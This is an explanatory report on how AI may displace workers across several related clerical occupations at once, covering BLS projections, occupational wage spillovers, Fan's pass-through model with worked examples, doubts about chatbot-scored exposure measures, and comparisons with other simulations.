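# When AI displaces workers from several related occupations at once: wages, lasting earnings losses, regions and politics

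## How job losses in one occupation reach workers in another

In labour economics, displacement is the loss of a job because the employer closes, shrinks or no longer needs the work. It excludes quitting and dismissal for misconduct. Economists have studied displaced workers for decades, mostly after plant closures, mass layoffs and surges of imports. Among other things, they look for scarring, a loss of earnings or employment that lasts for years after the job ends. This research only partly covers displacement by artificial intelligence, because software that reads, writes and answers questions may take over work in many office occupations within the same few years, and office workers who lose a job usually look for the next one in those same occupations.

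If an insurance company closes its data-entry department, a clerk who worked there will look first for work that uses the skills she already has, such as billing at a hospital, order processing at a wholesaler or customer service at a call centre. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) describes customer service representatives as handling complaints, processing orders and answering questions, so their work overlaps with order processing. Occupations like these are adjacent, meaning that workers move between them easily because the skills are similar. A worker pool is the group of people who could do, and would consider, the same set of jobs.

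If only data entry shrinks, a data entry clerk can usually move to a related occupation, perhaps for slightly better pay. That protection fails in a clustered shock, when demand falls in several related occupations at once. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) already expects a small shock of this kind. The figures below come from two of its August 2026 tables, *Fastest declining occupations* and *Occupations with the largest job declines*. BLS expects total US employment to grow by 3.5% over the decade the tables cover.

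| Occupation | Jobs, 2025 | Projected jobs, 2035 | Change | Median pay, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | 131,800 | 98,200 | −25.5% | $41,340 |
| Order clerks | 78,900 | 65,100 | −17.5% | $46,170 |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 159,600 | 134,300 | −15.9% | $58,260 |
| File clerks | 76,200 | 64,200 | −15.8% | $43,600 |
| General office clerks | 2,600,000 | 2,443,700 | −6.0% | $45,010 |
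| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,532,400 | 1,446,800 | −5.6% | $50,670 |
| Customer service representatives | 2,666,000 | 2,524,100 | −5.3% | $44,770 |

AI can be expected to affect related occupations at the same time, because the similar tasks that let workers move between two occupations also expose both to the same software. A program that can read an invoice and fill in a form can do part of the work in every occupation in the table. Tianyu Fan's *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) starts from this overlap and describes workers as "most mobile precisely where mobility provides the least benefit."

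### From exposure to a lost job

AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or speed up. High exposure doesn't by itself mean that workers are about to lose their jobs, though public discussion often treats it that way. Researchers usually estimate exposure by taking a government list of each occupation's tasks and asking experts or a language model to rate each one. In one common version, a task counts as exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half.

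That procedure doesn't measure what employers do. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* sorts 831 occupations into four groups by combining five such data sources, and BLS explicitly warns that exposure does not imply job loss or any effect on wages. The categories are relative, so "very high" means high compared with other occupations. The three sources that rate what AI could do are also based on the AI of mid-2023 or earlier, which is now a serious limitation.

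Ratings of how exposed occupations are to AI also differ. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at the International Labour Organization and two British universities, compares several measures. On one, the five most exposed occupations are all clerical: data entry keyers, typists, billing clerks, new accounts clerks and loan clerks. On another, which matches the text of AI patents to job descriptions, the top five include astronomers and marine engineers. Whether the other jobs open to a data-entry clerk appear to be at risk therefore depends on the measure, though several of them give similar results for clerical work.

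The next step after exposure is task automation, in which an employer actually hands some of the work to software. In the standard economic account, a firm compares the cost of a worker and a machine for each task and picks the cheaper. Law, habit and the cost of reorganising an office can delay the switch. If software does a third of a clerk's tasks, the clerk may spend the day on the other two thirds.

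If the firm does end up needing less labour, it can dismiss people, which is displacement, or stop replacing those who leave. Reduced hiring displaces nobody, but it leaves fewer openings for everyone looking for work. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. When AI cost 70% of a human wage, unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points, with dismissals accounting for 7.2 of every 12.2 jobs lost and reduced hiring for the rest. When AI cost as much as a person, firms dismissed nobody, and unemployment rose by 9.2 points, entirely through reduced hiring. The sizes of these effects depend on how Fofanah built the model, but the simulation does show that a labour market can deteriorate badly without layoffs, so layoff counts alone are a poor warning sign.

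### Three channels of spillover

Occupational spillover is the effect of lost demand for workers in one occupation on wages and jobs in another. It can occur through at least three channels.

Job losses in one occupation affect workers in another most directly through competition for the remaining jobs. For example, a displaced data-entry clerk and forty of her former colleagues might apply for the same hospital billing job. If one of them gets it, she takes the place of someone who would otherwise have been hired, such as a school leaver or a billing clerk hoping to change hospitals. With more applicants than it needs, the hospital can also fill the post at a lower wage.

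Workers who keep their jobs and never apply elsewhere can lose too, because their bargaining power depends on their outside option, the best alternative job they could get. A billing clerk who asks for a raise has leverage if a nearby wholesaler would hire her. Once the wholesaler has automated its order desk, or has many applications from displaced clerks, her employer can refuse the raise and expect her to stay. Her pay stagnates even though her own work has not been automated. This loss is hard to see in the data because no job ends and nobody moves.

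The remaining channel is the local economy. Displaced workers spend less in local shops and restaurants, which then need fewer staff. Firms that sold services to the shrinking employer lose a customer, and the businesses that remain have fewer suppliers and partners nearby. These losses are felt across the local labour market, the area in which most people both live and work (US studies call it a commuting zone), and they affect hairdressers and cooks as well as clerks. Studies of mass layoffs measure how large the losses are. This channel may be weaker for AI than it was for factory closures. A 2026 review from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, points out that office and administrative work is not especially concentrated in particular local labour markets, so people at risk may still find plenty of openings nearby. But if clerical demand falls everywhere at once, a displaced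 clerk gains little by moving to another city.

### An invented example

A hypothetical example shows how much the clustering matters. Suppose five adjacent occupations employ 100,000 workers each, and each has 10,000 openings a year because 10,000 people leave and employers replace them. That rate is realistic, since BLS expects about 144,100 openings a year for bookkeeping clerks, or a little over 9% of the jobs in the occupation.

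In an example with five related occupations, each normally has 10,000 openings. If one occupation dismisses 20,000 workers while the other four carry on as before, those workers have 40,000 openings in the other four, or two each. If all five dismiss 20,000 workers and halve their hiring, 100,000 people compete for 25,000 openings, or four people per opening. The ratio of displaced workers to openings is eight times higher, although the first occupation cut the same number of jobs in both cases. Even without the cut in hiring, there would be two people per opening.

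This overstates the contrast somewhat, because displaced workers also compete with newcomers such as school leavers, parents returning to work and people from unrelated jobs. In an ordinary year, about 50,000 newcomers fill the 50,000 openings. If they all keep applying, the shock to one occupation leaves 70,000 people competing for 40,000 openings, or 1.75 per opening. The clustered shock leaves 150,000 competing for 25,000, or six per opening. The clustered shock therefore produces about three and a half times as many applicants per opening, rather than eight times as many. But if every applicant has an equal chance, about 42,000 of the 125,000 people who miss out in the clustered case are newcomers rather than displaced workers.

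In a real labour market, wages would fall, some employers would hire more at the lower wage, and some workers would give up on office work. Pass-through is the share of a fall in labour demand that ends up as lower wages instead of as workers moving elsewhere. It depends on the elasticity of substitution between occupations, meaning how strongly workers shift between occupations when relative wages change. Economists need a formal model to estimate pass-through.

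### Forces that work the other way

AI can also create work by making output cheaper. If a clerk with AI handles twice as many customer requests, the employer needs half the labour per request, so employment stays the same only if the number of requests doubles. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain, lower prices raise employment when customers respond by buying much more, either of the same product or of something else. Demand for invoices seems unlikely to double, because businesses don't need more of them just because they are cheaper to process. Customer service could grow more, since many firms now answer fewer questions than their customers would like to ask.

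The responsiveness of demand also explains an odd result in the simulation where AI systems compete for jobs. Fofanah found that the cheaper AI was relative to people, the fewer human jobs were lost in total, because firms with very cheap AI expanded. Mediocre technology may therefore be the worst for workers. Economists use the term "so-so automation" for machines that are barely better than the people they replace, so that workers lose their tasks and the economy gains very little.

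New tasks also help offset job losses. Earlier waves of technology created occupations such as app developer and drone pilot, and the Brookings review cites research showing that new occupations added to employment, particularly where an innovation assisted workers instead of replacing them. Growth in existing occupations helps too. In BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026), the US economy adds 5.9 million jobs by 2035, and employment in healthcare support grows by 13.3%.

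The clerk's prospects depend on which occupations this growth occurs in. She could become a home health aide, as many people will, but she would use little of what she learned in data entry. New jobs outside the worker pool can keep national unemployment low without easing competition inside it.

Retirement and ordinary turnover may be the largest offset to job losses in the short run. BLS counts openings in an occupation as net new jobs plus separations, meaning people who leave the labour force or move to a different occupation. According to BLS's *Occupational openings and separations*, separations provide many more openings than growth does in most occupations, so a shrinking occupation can go on hiring. For office and administrative support, BLS projects about 1.7 million openings a year and a loss of 752,100 jobs over the decade, or about 75,000 a year. That would be more than twenty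 openings for every job lost.

Turnover can absorb job cuts without dismissals only if the cuts are slow enough. In the invented example, an occupation can cut 20,000 jobs over ten years by leaving 2,000 of its 10,000 annual openings unfilled. To make the same cut in two years without dismissals, it must stop hiring altogether. If it makes the cut in one year, at least 10,000 people lose their jobs.

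The BLS projections are close to the slow case by design. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that the agency assumes technology will progress about as it has in the past and adjusts conservatively for new technologies. At least one survey result suggests that the projected losses could be too small. The Daily Herald reported in May 2026 that, in a separate BLS survey, the number of customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, which is nearly the whole loss that BLS projects for the next ten years. One year of one survey is weak evidence, and it does not show how much of the fall was due to AI.

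### What a comparison between occupations can measure

A relative effect is the difference between more and less affected groups, and it does not show whether each group gained or lost. If wages in highly exposed occupations fell by 3 percentage points relative to wages in less exposed ones, exposed workers may have lost 2% while the others gained 1%, or they may have lost 6% while the others lost 3%. The total effect is the change compared with a world in which AI had not arrived.

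According to the Brookings review, most of the recent research on AI and labour demand compares occupations that are more exposed to AI with those that are less exposed, because there is no second economy without AI to use as a comparison. Changes in interest rates, the aftermath of the pandemic and AI all came within a few years of one another, and comparing occupations removes whatever affected all of them equally. It also removes any effect of AI that all occupations share. Fan leaves out economy-wide productivity gains for this reason, since they raise wages in every occupation proportionally and so cancel out of an analysis of relative wages. Some rival explanations also remain, because exposed occupations differ from the rest in how much they over-hired during the pandemic and how easily people can do the work from home.

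Spillovers make the gap between more and less exposed occupations even harder to interpret. When displaced clerks take jobs in less exposed occupations and push down wages there, the gap narrows and AI looks less harmful than it was. Among exposed occupations, a ranking by exposure combines AI's direct effects and spillovers in a single number. For example, a billing clerk's pay may fall partly because of AI in billing and partly because former data-entry clerks have applied for billing jobs.

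No past shock combined all the features of fast AI adoption across related jobs, so the evidence has to come from several kinds of research. Industrial automation clustered in adjacent occupations, but it spread over decades. Imports from China hit some American regions quickly and hard, but they mainly affected factory work and left many other places almost untouched. The number of typists and telephone operators fell while most other office work was still growing. A mass layoff is sudden but usually involves one employer, and a recession reaches nearly every occupation but eventually ends. Economic models can represent the clustering directly, but they rely on assumptions about how people move. Panel studies, which follow the same workers for years, measure lasting earnings losses, and research on shrinking occupations, mass layoffs and trade shocks can isolate individual channels. Payroll,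 register and survey data from the past few years cover AI itself, but only its early stages. Research on voting and compensation covers how voters and governments responded to earlier losses.

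## Why a shared worker pool turns lost demand into lower wages

The invented example of five related occupations covered applicants per opening but not wages. Predicting wages requires knowing how many workers leave an occupation when its pay falls, and whether demand is also falling for the jobs they would move to. Fan, an economist at Yale, built a model around these two factors and estimated it for 306 US occupations. The figures below come from the December 2025 version of Fan's paper.

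### How workers choose an occupation

Each worker in the model can take any occupation but is better at some than at others. She picks the occupation where the wage multiplied by her productivity is highest. In the main version, a gifted billing clerk earns the same as her colleagues but finds the work easier, so the job is worth more to her.

Someone who is good at billing is usually good at payroll too, but may be bad at welding. Fan represents this with a parameter, ρ (rho), which measures how closely a worker's productivity in one occupation matches her productivity in others that use the same skill. At ρ = 0, the two are unrelated. As ρ approaches 1, a billing clerk would be almost equally good at payroll, so a small difference in pay would make her switch.

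How readily workers move between occupations that use different skills depends on another parameter, θ (theta). It is low when most people are far better at their own kind of work than at any other, so even a large pay gap leads few of them to switch. For moves between occupations that share a skill, the equivalent is θ/(1 − ρ), which is larger than θ whenever ρ is above zero.

σ (sigma) measures how readily employers replace one occupation's labour with another's. If pay in one occupation falls by 1% relative to the rest, employers want about σ% more of its workers. The model represents AI as a drop in the share of an occupation's tasks that employers give to people, which lowers demand for its workers at any given wage.

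### The pass-through formula

Suppose demand for billing clerks falls far enough to cut their pay by 10% if nobody left. Some clerks do leave. Each 1% fall in pay drives out λ% of them, where λ (lambda) is the elasticity of substitution for this particular shock. Those who remain are scarcer, and each 1% fall in their number raises the wage by 1/σ%. If the final fall in pay is w%, then

w = 10 − (λ/σ) × w, which gives w = 10 × σ/(σ + λ).

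The fraction σ/(σ + λ) is the pass-through. When λ is zero, nobody gains by moving and wages fall by the full 10%. When λ is very large, workers leave at the slightest fall in pay, and the wage hardly changes.

Economists have long used this formula for a single market. Fan's addition is that λ depends on which occupations lose demand together. Any set of gains and losses across occupations splits into basic patterns, and each pattern has its own λ and its own pass-through. (Mathematically, the patterns are eigenvectors of the matrix that records how employment in each occupation responds to the wage in every other, and the λs are its eigenvalues.)

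### Four occupations

Fan illustrates the point with four occupations of equal size, two cognitive and two manual, here called billing, payroll, welding and roofing. The values θ = 1.10 and, for cognitive skills, ρ = 0.77 are Fan's estimates, while σ = 1.34 comes from a 2023 study of machinery and occupations by Caunedo, Jaume and Keller. Using 0.77 for the manual pair as well simplifies the arithmetic and doesn't affect any result below for the office jobs.

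Suppose AI reduces demand for billing clerks alone, by enough to cut their wage 10% if nobody could move. That shock is the sum of three patterns:

| Pattern | Billing | Payroll | Welding | Roofing | λ | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four fall together | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 100% |
| Office work falls, manual work rises | −2.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 | 1.10 | 54.9% |
| Billing falls, payroll rises | −5.0 | +5.0 | 0 | 0 | 4.78 | 21.9% |
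| Sum | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |

The value 4.78 is θ/(1 − ρ), or 1.10/0.23. The pass-through of 54.9% is 1.34/(1.34 + 1.10), and 21.9% is 1.34/(1.34 + 4.78). Multiplying each pattern by its pass-through and adding up gives the changes in wages:

- Billing falls by 2.5 + (2.5 × 0.549) + (5 × 0.219) = 5.0%.
- Payroll falls by 2.5 + (2.5 × 0.549) − (5 × 0.219) = 2.8%.
- Welding and roofing each fall by 2.5 − (2.5 × 0.549) = 1.1%.

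The billing wage fell by 5.03 points less than it would have if nobody had moved. Multiplying this difference by σ gives the fall in billing employment, 1.34 × 5.03 = 6.7%. Employment rose by 3.7% in payroll and by 1.5% in each manual occupation.

If the same shock hits billing and payroll together, it splits into a 5% fall in demand for all four occupations and a second change in which demand falls by 5% for the two office occupations and rises by 5% for the two manual ones. Each office wage falls by 5 + (5 × 0.549) = 7.7%, and office employment falls by only 1.34 × (10 − 7.746) = 3.0%.

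| Shock | Billing wage | Billing jobs | Payroll wage | Payroll jobs | Manual wages | Manual jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing only | −5.0% | −6.7% | −2.8% | +3.7% | −1.1% | +1.5% |
| Billing and payroll | −7.7% | −3.0% | −7.7% | −3.0% | −2.3% | +3.0% |

When only billing loses demand, payroll clerks lose 2.8% of their pay even though AI hasn't affected their work. Billing clerks move into payroll and push down the wage there, an effect called occupational spillover. When both occupations lose demand, workers gain little by moving between them because pay has fallen equally in both. Their only other option is manual work, and few move into it.

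Billing clerks also lose more in the clustered case because the total shock is twice as large. If the additional shock hit welding instead of payroll, billing pay would fall by 6.1%. So of the 2.8 percentage points that the payroll shock adds to billing clerks' losses, 1.1 would occur even if the shock hit a distant occupation, and about 1.7 occur because payroll is closely related to billing.

In the clustered shock, billing pay falls one and a half times as much as in the isolated case, while billing employment falls less than half as much. Employment figures alone would therefore make the clustered shock look milder than it is.

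These sums leave out the change in total output. If AI makes the economy much more productive, every figure in the wage columns could be higher, perhaps above zero, but the gaps between occupations would stay the same. Billing pay would still fall 3.8 points relative to manual pay in the isolated case and 5.5 points in the clustered one.

### What the estimates show for real occupations

To place real occupations in such a model, Fan used O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what each occupation involves. Fan used a statistical procedure to condense about 200 ratings of skills, knowledge and working conditions into three dimensions: cognitive, manual and interpersonal. Fan then asked ChatGPT whether generative AI could do each of 19,200 tasks without human help and, separately, whether robots, machines and ordinary software could. For generative AI, ChatGPT answered yes on about 6,000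 tasks, or about a third.

The estimates of how people move come from the automation of earlier decades. Fan first measured how that automation affected pay, using a survey that has followed the same American families since 1968 and comparing each worker's wage with their earlier wage in the same occupation. By 2019, pay in an occupation that machines could do entirely had fallen by about 45% relative to one that they could not do at all. Comparing occupational averages gives only about 26%, because the people who stay in an automated occupation tend to be best suited to it, which raises the average.

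Employment in those occupations fell too, which suggests a loss of demand, because pay would have risen if workers had instead become less willing to do these jobs. Fan then estimated the values of θ and ρ that best reproduce how employment shifted between 1980 and 2000 in eight groups defined by race and sex. For moves across skills, θ was 1.10, with a standard error of 0.23. Within a skill, the elasticity was 4.8 for cognitive occupations, 4.4 for interpersonal ones and 2.1 for manual ones. A standard model, which uses a single elasticity for every move, gives 3.12. That overstates how easily a welder can become an accountant and understates how easily a payroll clerk can move into billing.

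The standard model implies that 30% of any demand shock passes through to wages, since 1.34/(1.34 + 3.12) = 0.30. In Fan's model, the share ranges from 20% to 50% across occupations, and it is 40–45% for factory and transport workers, whom automation hit hardest. If demand for their work falls by 30%, their pay falls by up to 13.5%, compared with 9% in the standard model.

For AI the difference is smaller. Highly exposed occupations have a pass-through of about 35%, so the same 30% shock lowers pay by 10.5% rather than 9%. The highest rates, 40–45%, are in occupations that AI barely affects, where they apply to wage gains. Demand shifts towards these occupations, but office workers can't easily move into them, which raises pay for the people already there and holds it down inside the worker pool.

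Workers can recover part of a wage loss by changing occupation. Among workers whose wage falls by about a third, Fan estimates that moving recovers about 20% of the loss from automation and 27% of the loss from AI. The standard model estimates 30% for automation. The average gain from moving in response to automation was small for every group by race and sex, between 1.2% and 1.5% of pay. Black men's gains were in this range even though their initial losses were about 5 percentage points larger than those of white men.

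### How clustered AI is compared with earlier shocks

A shock can be spread across 306 occupations in hundreds of possible patterns. The pattern that workers find hardest to escape divides occupations that rely on cognitive skills from those that rely on manual skills. According to Fan, this pattern accounts for 44% of the variation in AI exposure across occupations, compared with 23% for automation. The AI share is 51% for men and 34% for women. For women, the automation share was only 10%, because they worked in a wider range of occupations.

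For that least escapable pattern, λ is between 1.8 and 2.0, which means a pass-through of 40–43%. The four-occupation example, with a λ of 1.10 and a pass-through of 55%, exaggerates how hard it is for workers to move to other occupations, because real occupations mix skills. Licensed practical nurses and textile machine operators both have a cognitive skill share of 0.52, so neither occupation is completely out of reach for an office worker.

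The mixing of skills also helps explain why workers can recover better from AI than from automation, even when AI's effects are more clustered in related occupations. Cognitive skills transfer well between occupations, and AI doesn't threaten all the occupations that use them. By Fan's scores, AI could do 86% of economists' tasks but only 28% of chief executives' and 8% of practical nurses'. A welder whose trade is shrinking has fewer safe occupations to move to, and his skills are worth less in them.

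The distances are probably too short, though, because Fan left O*NET's ratings of education and experience requirements out of the skill measures. The distance between a data-entry clerk and a nurse, for example, doesn't account for the training a nurse needs.

Fan also compares technology with the rise in Chinese imports into the United States after 1991, known as the China shock, which was more dispersed across occupations because factories employ engineers and managers as well as machine operators. The largest part of the China shock, 34%, falls on a pattern with a λ of 2.1, which corresponds to a pass-through of 39%. That is only slightly lower than on AI's main pattern, so the contrast is smaller than Fan's description of "flexible adjustment pathways" suggests. Population ageing is a clearer case of a dispersed shock. It has shifted demand between occupations in patterns with λ above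 2.5, where pass-through is at most 35%. None of these figures accounts for geography, which mattered a great deal for Chinese imports.

### If AI arrives by 2030

The elasticities above describe adjustment over decades. To study faster change, Fan built a version of the model in which workers look ahead and can switch occupation each year, but switching is costly. It uses 15 groups of similar occupations and data on how Americans moved between them from 1976 to 2019. Year by year, workers respond very little to pay. When another group's wage is 10% higher, the number who move there, relative to the number who stay, rises by less than 1%.

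Fan first ran this model on automation since 1985. Employment shifts absorbed about two-thirds of the change in demand, and lower relative wages absorbed the rest. Moving between occupations made up for about half of the lost pay. Automation was gradual enough that young people could avoid shrinking occupations and older workers could retire from them, although the model does not include age and lets some workers change occupation each year.

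In the AI scenario, AI reduces relative demand by as much as automation did over several decades, but by 2030. Employment shifts absorb less than a third of the change at first, and wages absorb the rest. Pay in the most exposed occupations drops sharply until 2030 and then recovers slowly. Employment absorbs another third over the following decades, and moving makes up for about a third of the lost pay during the transition. In the long run the labour market absorbs about as much of a fast shock as of a slow one, but with a fast shock workers first spend years on lower pay.

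This is a thought experiment about speed, and Fan gives no probability that it will happen. The low response to pay also depends partly on how Fan grouped the occupations. Similar occupations share a group, so a move from billing to payroll isn't counted, and the data include only the more difficult moves between groups. Fan notes that this helps explain why the estimate is much lower than an earlier one that used the same method. The share of lost pay that workers make up also isn't comparable with the 20% and 27% above, because workers in this version draw new talents each year, which makes moving more rewarding.

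### Exposure scored by a chatbot

The reliability of the 44% figure depends on how well ChatGPT rated 19,200 tasks. Fan found a correlation of 0.825 between these scores and an established 2024 measure based on task ratings by people and GPT-4. But in a later paper, *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three leading AI models the same tasks and instructions. Average exposure differed 3.6-fold between the models, and agreement on individual tasks was as low as 57%. When the researchers used the scores to estimate AI's effect on employment by county, the result ranged from a significant loss to an insignificant gain, depending on which model rated the tasks.

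Different AI models can give very different estimates of how exposed a single occupation is. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reported that economists were 10% exposed according to GPT-4, just over 50% according to GPT-5 and 80% according to Claude. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an account of the same research, adds that accountants rank high with Claude 4.5 and much lower with a Google model.

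The results in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) are more reassuring. Three AI models scored nearly 18,000 tasks, and each model's resulting scores for 894 occupations correlated with human ratings at 0.85 to 0.89. The two findings are compatible, since raters can disagree about how exposed jobs are overall and still rank them similarly. The ranking matters more for Fan's purpose. If one chatbot rated every occupation twice as exposed as another did, the share of variation on each pattern would be the same. But the higher ratings would produce larger predicted wage losses, because Fan multiplies each occupation's exposure score by the effect that automation had on pay.

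However, rankings shift somewhat as models improve. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) found that scores for public-sector roles from older and newer versions of the same AI models correlated at only 0.54 for one family of models and 0.36 for another. Scores differed most between models on administrative and clerical tasks, which determine whether a data-entry clerk's neighbouring occupations are exposed too.

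Rai (2026) raises a deeper objection in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, concluding that scores based on judgement largely relabel cognitive work as AI exposure. Rai found that the GPT-4 version of the measure Fan used as a check has a correlation of 0.70 with an index of how much cognitive ability an occupation needs, and of −0.83 with an index of manual ability. A measure based on patents is almost unrelated to the GPT-4 scores.

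If that holds for Fan's scores too, part of the clustering comes from how the scores are constructed. Fan's main axis runs from manual to cognitive skills, and a score that mostly repeats an occupation's position on that axis will cluster along it. Such a score would also miss differences between cognitive occupations, which is where a displaced office worker would look for other work. But some of the correlation must be real, because software that reads and writes affects cognitive work more than roofing. Nurses and chief executives also have low scores, so Fan's scores don't simply follow the axis. The clustering of AI is probably real, but the 44% figure is probably too high, and measuring by how much would require repeating the calculation with other scores.

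Data on actual job moves are consistent with the model. *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap* (Song, Brand and colleagues, 2026) tracks US workers in shrinking occupations with high AI exposure. These workers changed occupation more often than others, but they were 5.2 times as likely to enter another declining occupation as a growing one. Nearly 70% moved down or sideways. The results confirm that the nearest jobs are often declining too, but they don't prove that AI caused the declines, since clerical work was shrinking long before chatbots.

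### AI as another round of automation

Fan has no data on AI's effect on wages. Fan assumes that a given amount of AI exposure lowers pay as much as the same amount of automation exposure had by 2010. The estimated loss for each point of exposure is therefore based on the effects of industrial robots and office software, and only the exposure scores are specific to AI.

AI might not lower demand in those occupations. In the model in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change* (Carpena and Galle, 2026), better machines raise demand for the workers who use them if the extra sales from lower prices outweigh the replacement of workers by machines. Clustering would then help the office workers. Fan's formula applies to gains as well as losses, so a 10% rise in demand for both billing and payroll would raise pay by 7.7% in each, because few welders could switch into those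 jobs and share the gain.

AI may also change who belongs to the worker pool. Fan treats the skills that each occupation needs as fixed. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, argue that AI can lower the expertise required to enter an occupation, so that more people could do it. A displaced clerk would then have more occupations to move to, which would raise λ and reduce pass-through. But occupations whose pay had depended on scarce expertise would also face new competitors. Workers there could lose pay even if demand for their work did not fall, and Fan's calculations for AI do not include this effect.

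### Elasticities from earlier decades

It is unclear how well estimates from 1980 to 2000 describe workers in the late 2020s, but Fan got nearly the same values for 1980 to 2010. The estimates are less precise for smaller groups. For white women alone, θ is 2.29 with a standard error of 2.08, which is compatible with almost any degree of movement between skills.

The four-occupation example is fairly robust to this uncertainty. Moving θ by one standard error in either direction changes the wage loss in the clustered case from 7.7% to between 7.5% and 8.0%. With the values for white women, which imply much easier movement between skills, the loss is 6.8% when both office occupations are hit and 4.3% when only billing is, so the penalty for clustering is about as large as before.

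More troubling, Fan reports in an appendix that when each occupation was put into a single category, such as cognitive or manual, most of the evidence that workers move more easily within a category than between categories disappeared, and the model behaved much like the standard one. Fan's explanation is that most occupations use several skills, so single categories separate similar jobs. That seems reasonable for a financial analyst who also deals with clients. But the main result then depends on measuring skills on continuous scales, and a simpler, more familiar way of grouping occupations doesn't reproduce it.

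The estimates are also valid only if automation was unrelated to other changes in who could or wanted to do each job. Between 1980 and 2000, many more women took paid work and many more people went to college. Allowing the value of education to change over time removes about a quarter of the measured effect of automation on wages.

### A model without unemployment

In Fan's model everyone always has a job, so when demand for their work falls, workers either take lower pay or move to another occupation. The data on yearly moves also leave out people who lost a job and were still looking a year later, because Fan kept only people in full-time work who had also worked at least half of the previous year.

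In the model, wages fall until everyone who wants a job has one, so it cannot reproduce the queue for openings in the invented example. In practice, minimum wages, contracts and employers' reluctance to cut pay prevent this, and where pay can't fall far enough, some of the lost demand turns into unemployment. Fan's estimates could then overstate the wage losses of people who keep their jobs and understate the harm to those who lose them.

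The assumption about talent errs in the other direction, towards understating wage losses. If being good at a job raises what a worker produces, rather than just making the work easier, the people who leave a shrinking occupation are those who produced the least there. Their departure removes little labour, so it does little to support the wage. In that version of the model, pass-through for the occupations most exposed to automation rises to 60–65%, so Fan regards the main estimates as a lower bound. That bound applies within a model where nobody is out of work. The estimate that workers recover 27% of a loss from AI also assumes that they go straight from one occupation to the next, so it is probably too optimistic for anyone who spends months without a job.

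## What other models predict for AI

Fan estimates how far pay falls when related occupations lose demand together. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had studied a similar process in their 2022 work on automation and US wage inequality, but they followed groups of workers instead of occupations. When machines take over some of a group's tasks, its members compete for tasks that other groups do. They win some of those tasks by accepting lower pay, which also reduces pay in groups whose own tasks have not been automated. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this a ripple effect.

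They describe the ripples with a propagation matrix, which has one row and one column for each group. Each entry gives the effect on the row group's pay when demand for the column group falls, after all rounds of competition. For example, displaced clerks may undercut receptionists, some of whom then try for building work and push down pay there too.

Here is an invented matrix for three groups of equal size:

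| | Clerks lose demand | Receptionists lose demand | Builders lose demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on clerks' pay | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Effect on receptionists' pay | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Effect on builders' pay | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Suppose AI takes over enough clerical tasks to cut clerks' pay by 10% if they could not change occupations. The first column shows that clerks lose 6%, receptionists 3% and builders 1%. If AI also reduces demand for receptionists by the same amount, adding the second column gives a loss of 9% for both clerks and receptionists. Builders lose only 2%, because few office workers can do building work. These figures leave out any gain from cheaper output.

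Economists can estimate such a matrix from past wages once a technology has spread. Koca (2025) notes in *AI Automation and Labor Market Outcomes* that this can't yet be done for AI, because firms are still adopting it. Instead, economists can use older data to estimate how people choose occupations, then add an assumed AI shock to the model and let workers and prices adjust.

### Four simulations

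Koca does this with German employment records, and Carpena and Galle do it with American census data. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) and *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) both use a survey that has followed one generation of Americans since 1979.

| Simulation | Data | How workers move | AI shock | Main result |
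|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpena and Galle | US census surveys, nine broad occupations | Usually more easily within routine or non-routine work than between the two; older workers move least | A 25% gain in speed for consultants, scaled to other jobs by AI exposure | Pay rises by 3.5% to 4.8%, least in technical and office jobs |
| Althoff and Reichardt | US survey of one generation, 93 occupations | Yearly choice, with a switching cost equivalent to losing 29% of pay; workers learn on the job | AI speeds up, takes over and simplifies tasks, in three scenarios | In the moderate scenario, average pay rises by 28% and inequality falls |
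| Freund and Mann (2025 version) | Same US survey, 38 kinds of task | Free switching, with skills fixed for life | AI fully takes over the processing of records | Record specialists lose, while colleagues who are good with customers gain |
| Koca | German records from 1998 to 2021, 34 occupations | Switching costs more between dissimilar occupations; talents are fixed | AI does, at no cost, every task that a chatbot judged automatable | Generalists do better than specialists |

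### Where displaced workers go

Carpena and Galle find the smallest differences between occupations, and a formula from the simplest version of their model helps explain why. If AI makes an occupation's output 1% cheaper relative to another's, the wage in that occupation falls, relative to the other, by about

(s − d) / (s + m − 1) %.

Here s measures how readily employers replace workers with machines, d how strongly customers respond to lower prices, and m how readily workers change occupation. With the values Carpena and Galle use to illustrate the model (s = 1.95, d = 1.34 and m = 2.9), the result is 0.16%, so a 10% cost advantage lowers relative pay by less than 2%.

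In Carpena and Galle's full simulation, pay rises by 4.8% for mechanics and transport workers and by 3.6% in administrative services. Their summary names administrative services as the occupation with the slowest wage growth, but their detailed results put scientific technicians slightly lower, at 3.5%. Technicians are less exposed to AI, but machines replace them more easily. Technicians' share of employment falls by 2.5%, and the people who leave hold down pay in other occupations. These ripple effects make wage gains more equal because the less exposed occupations gain less than they otherwise would.

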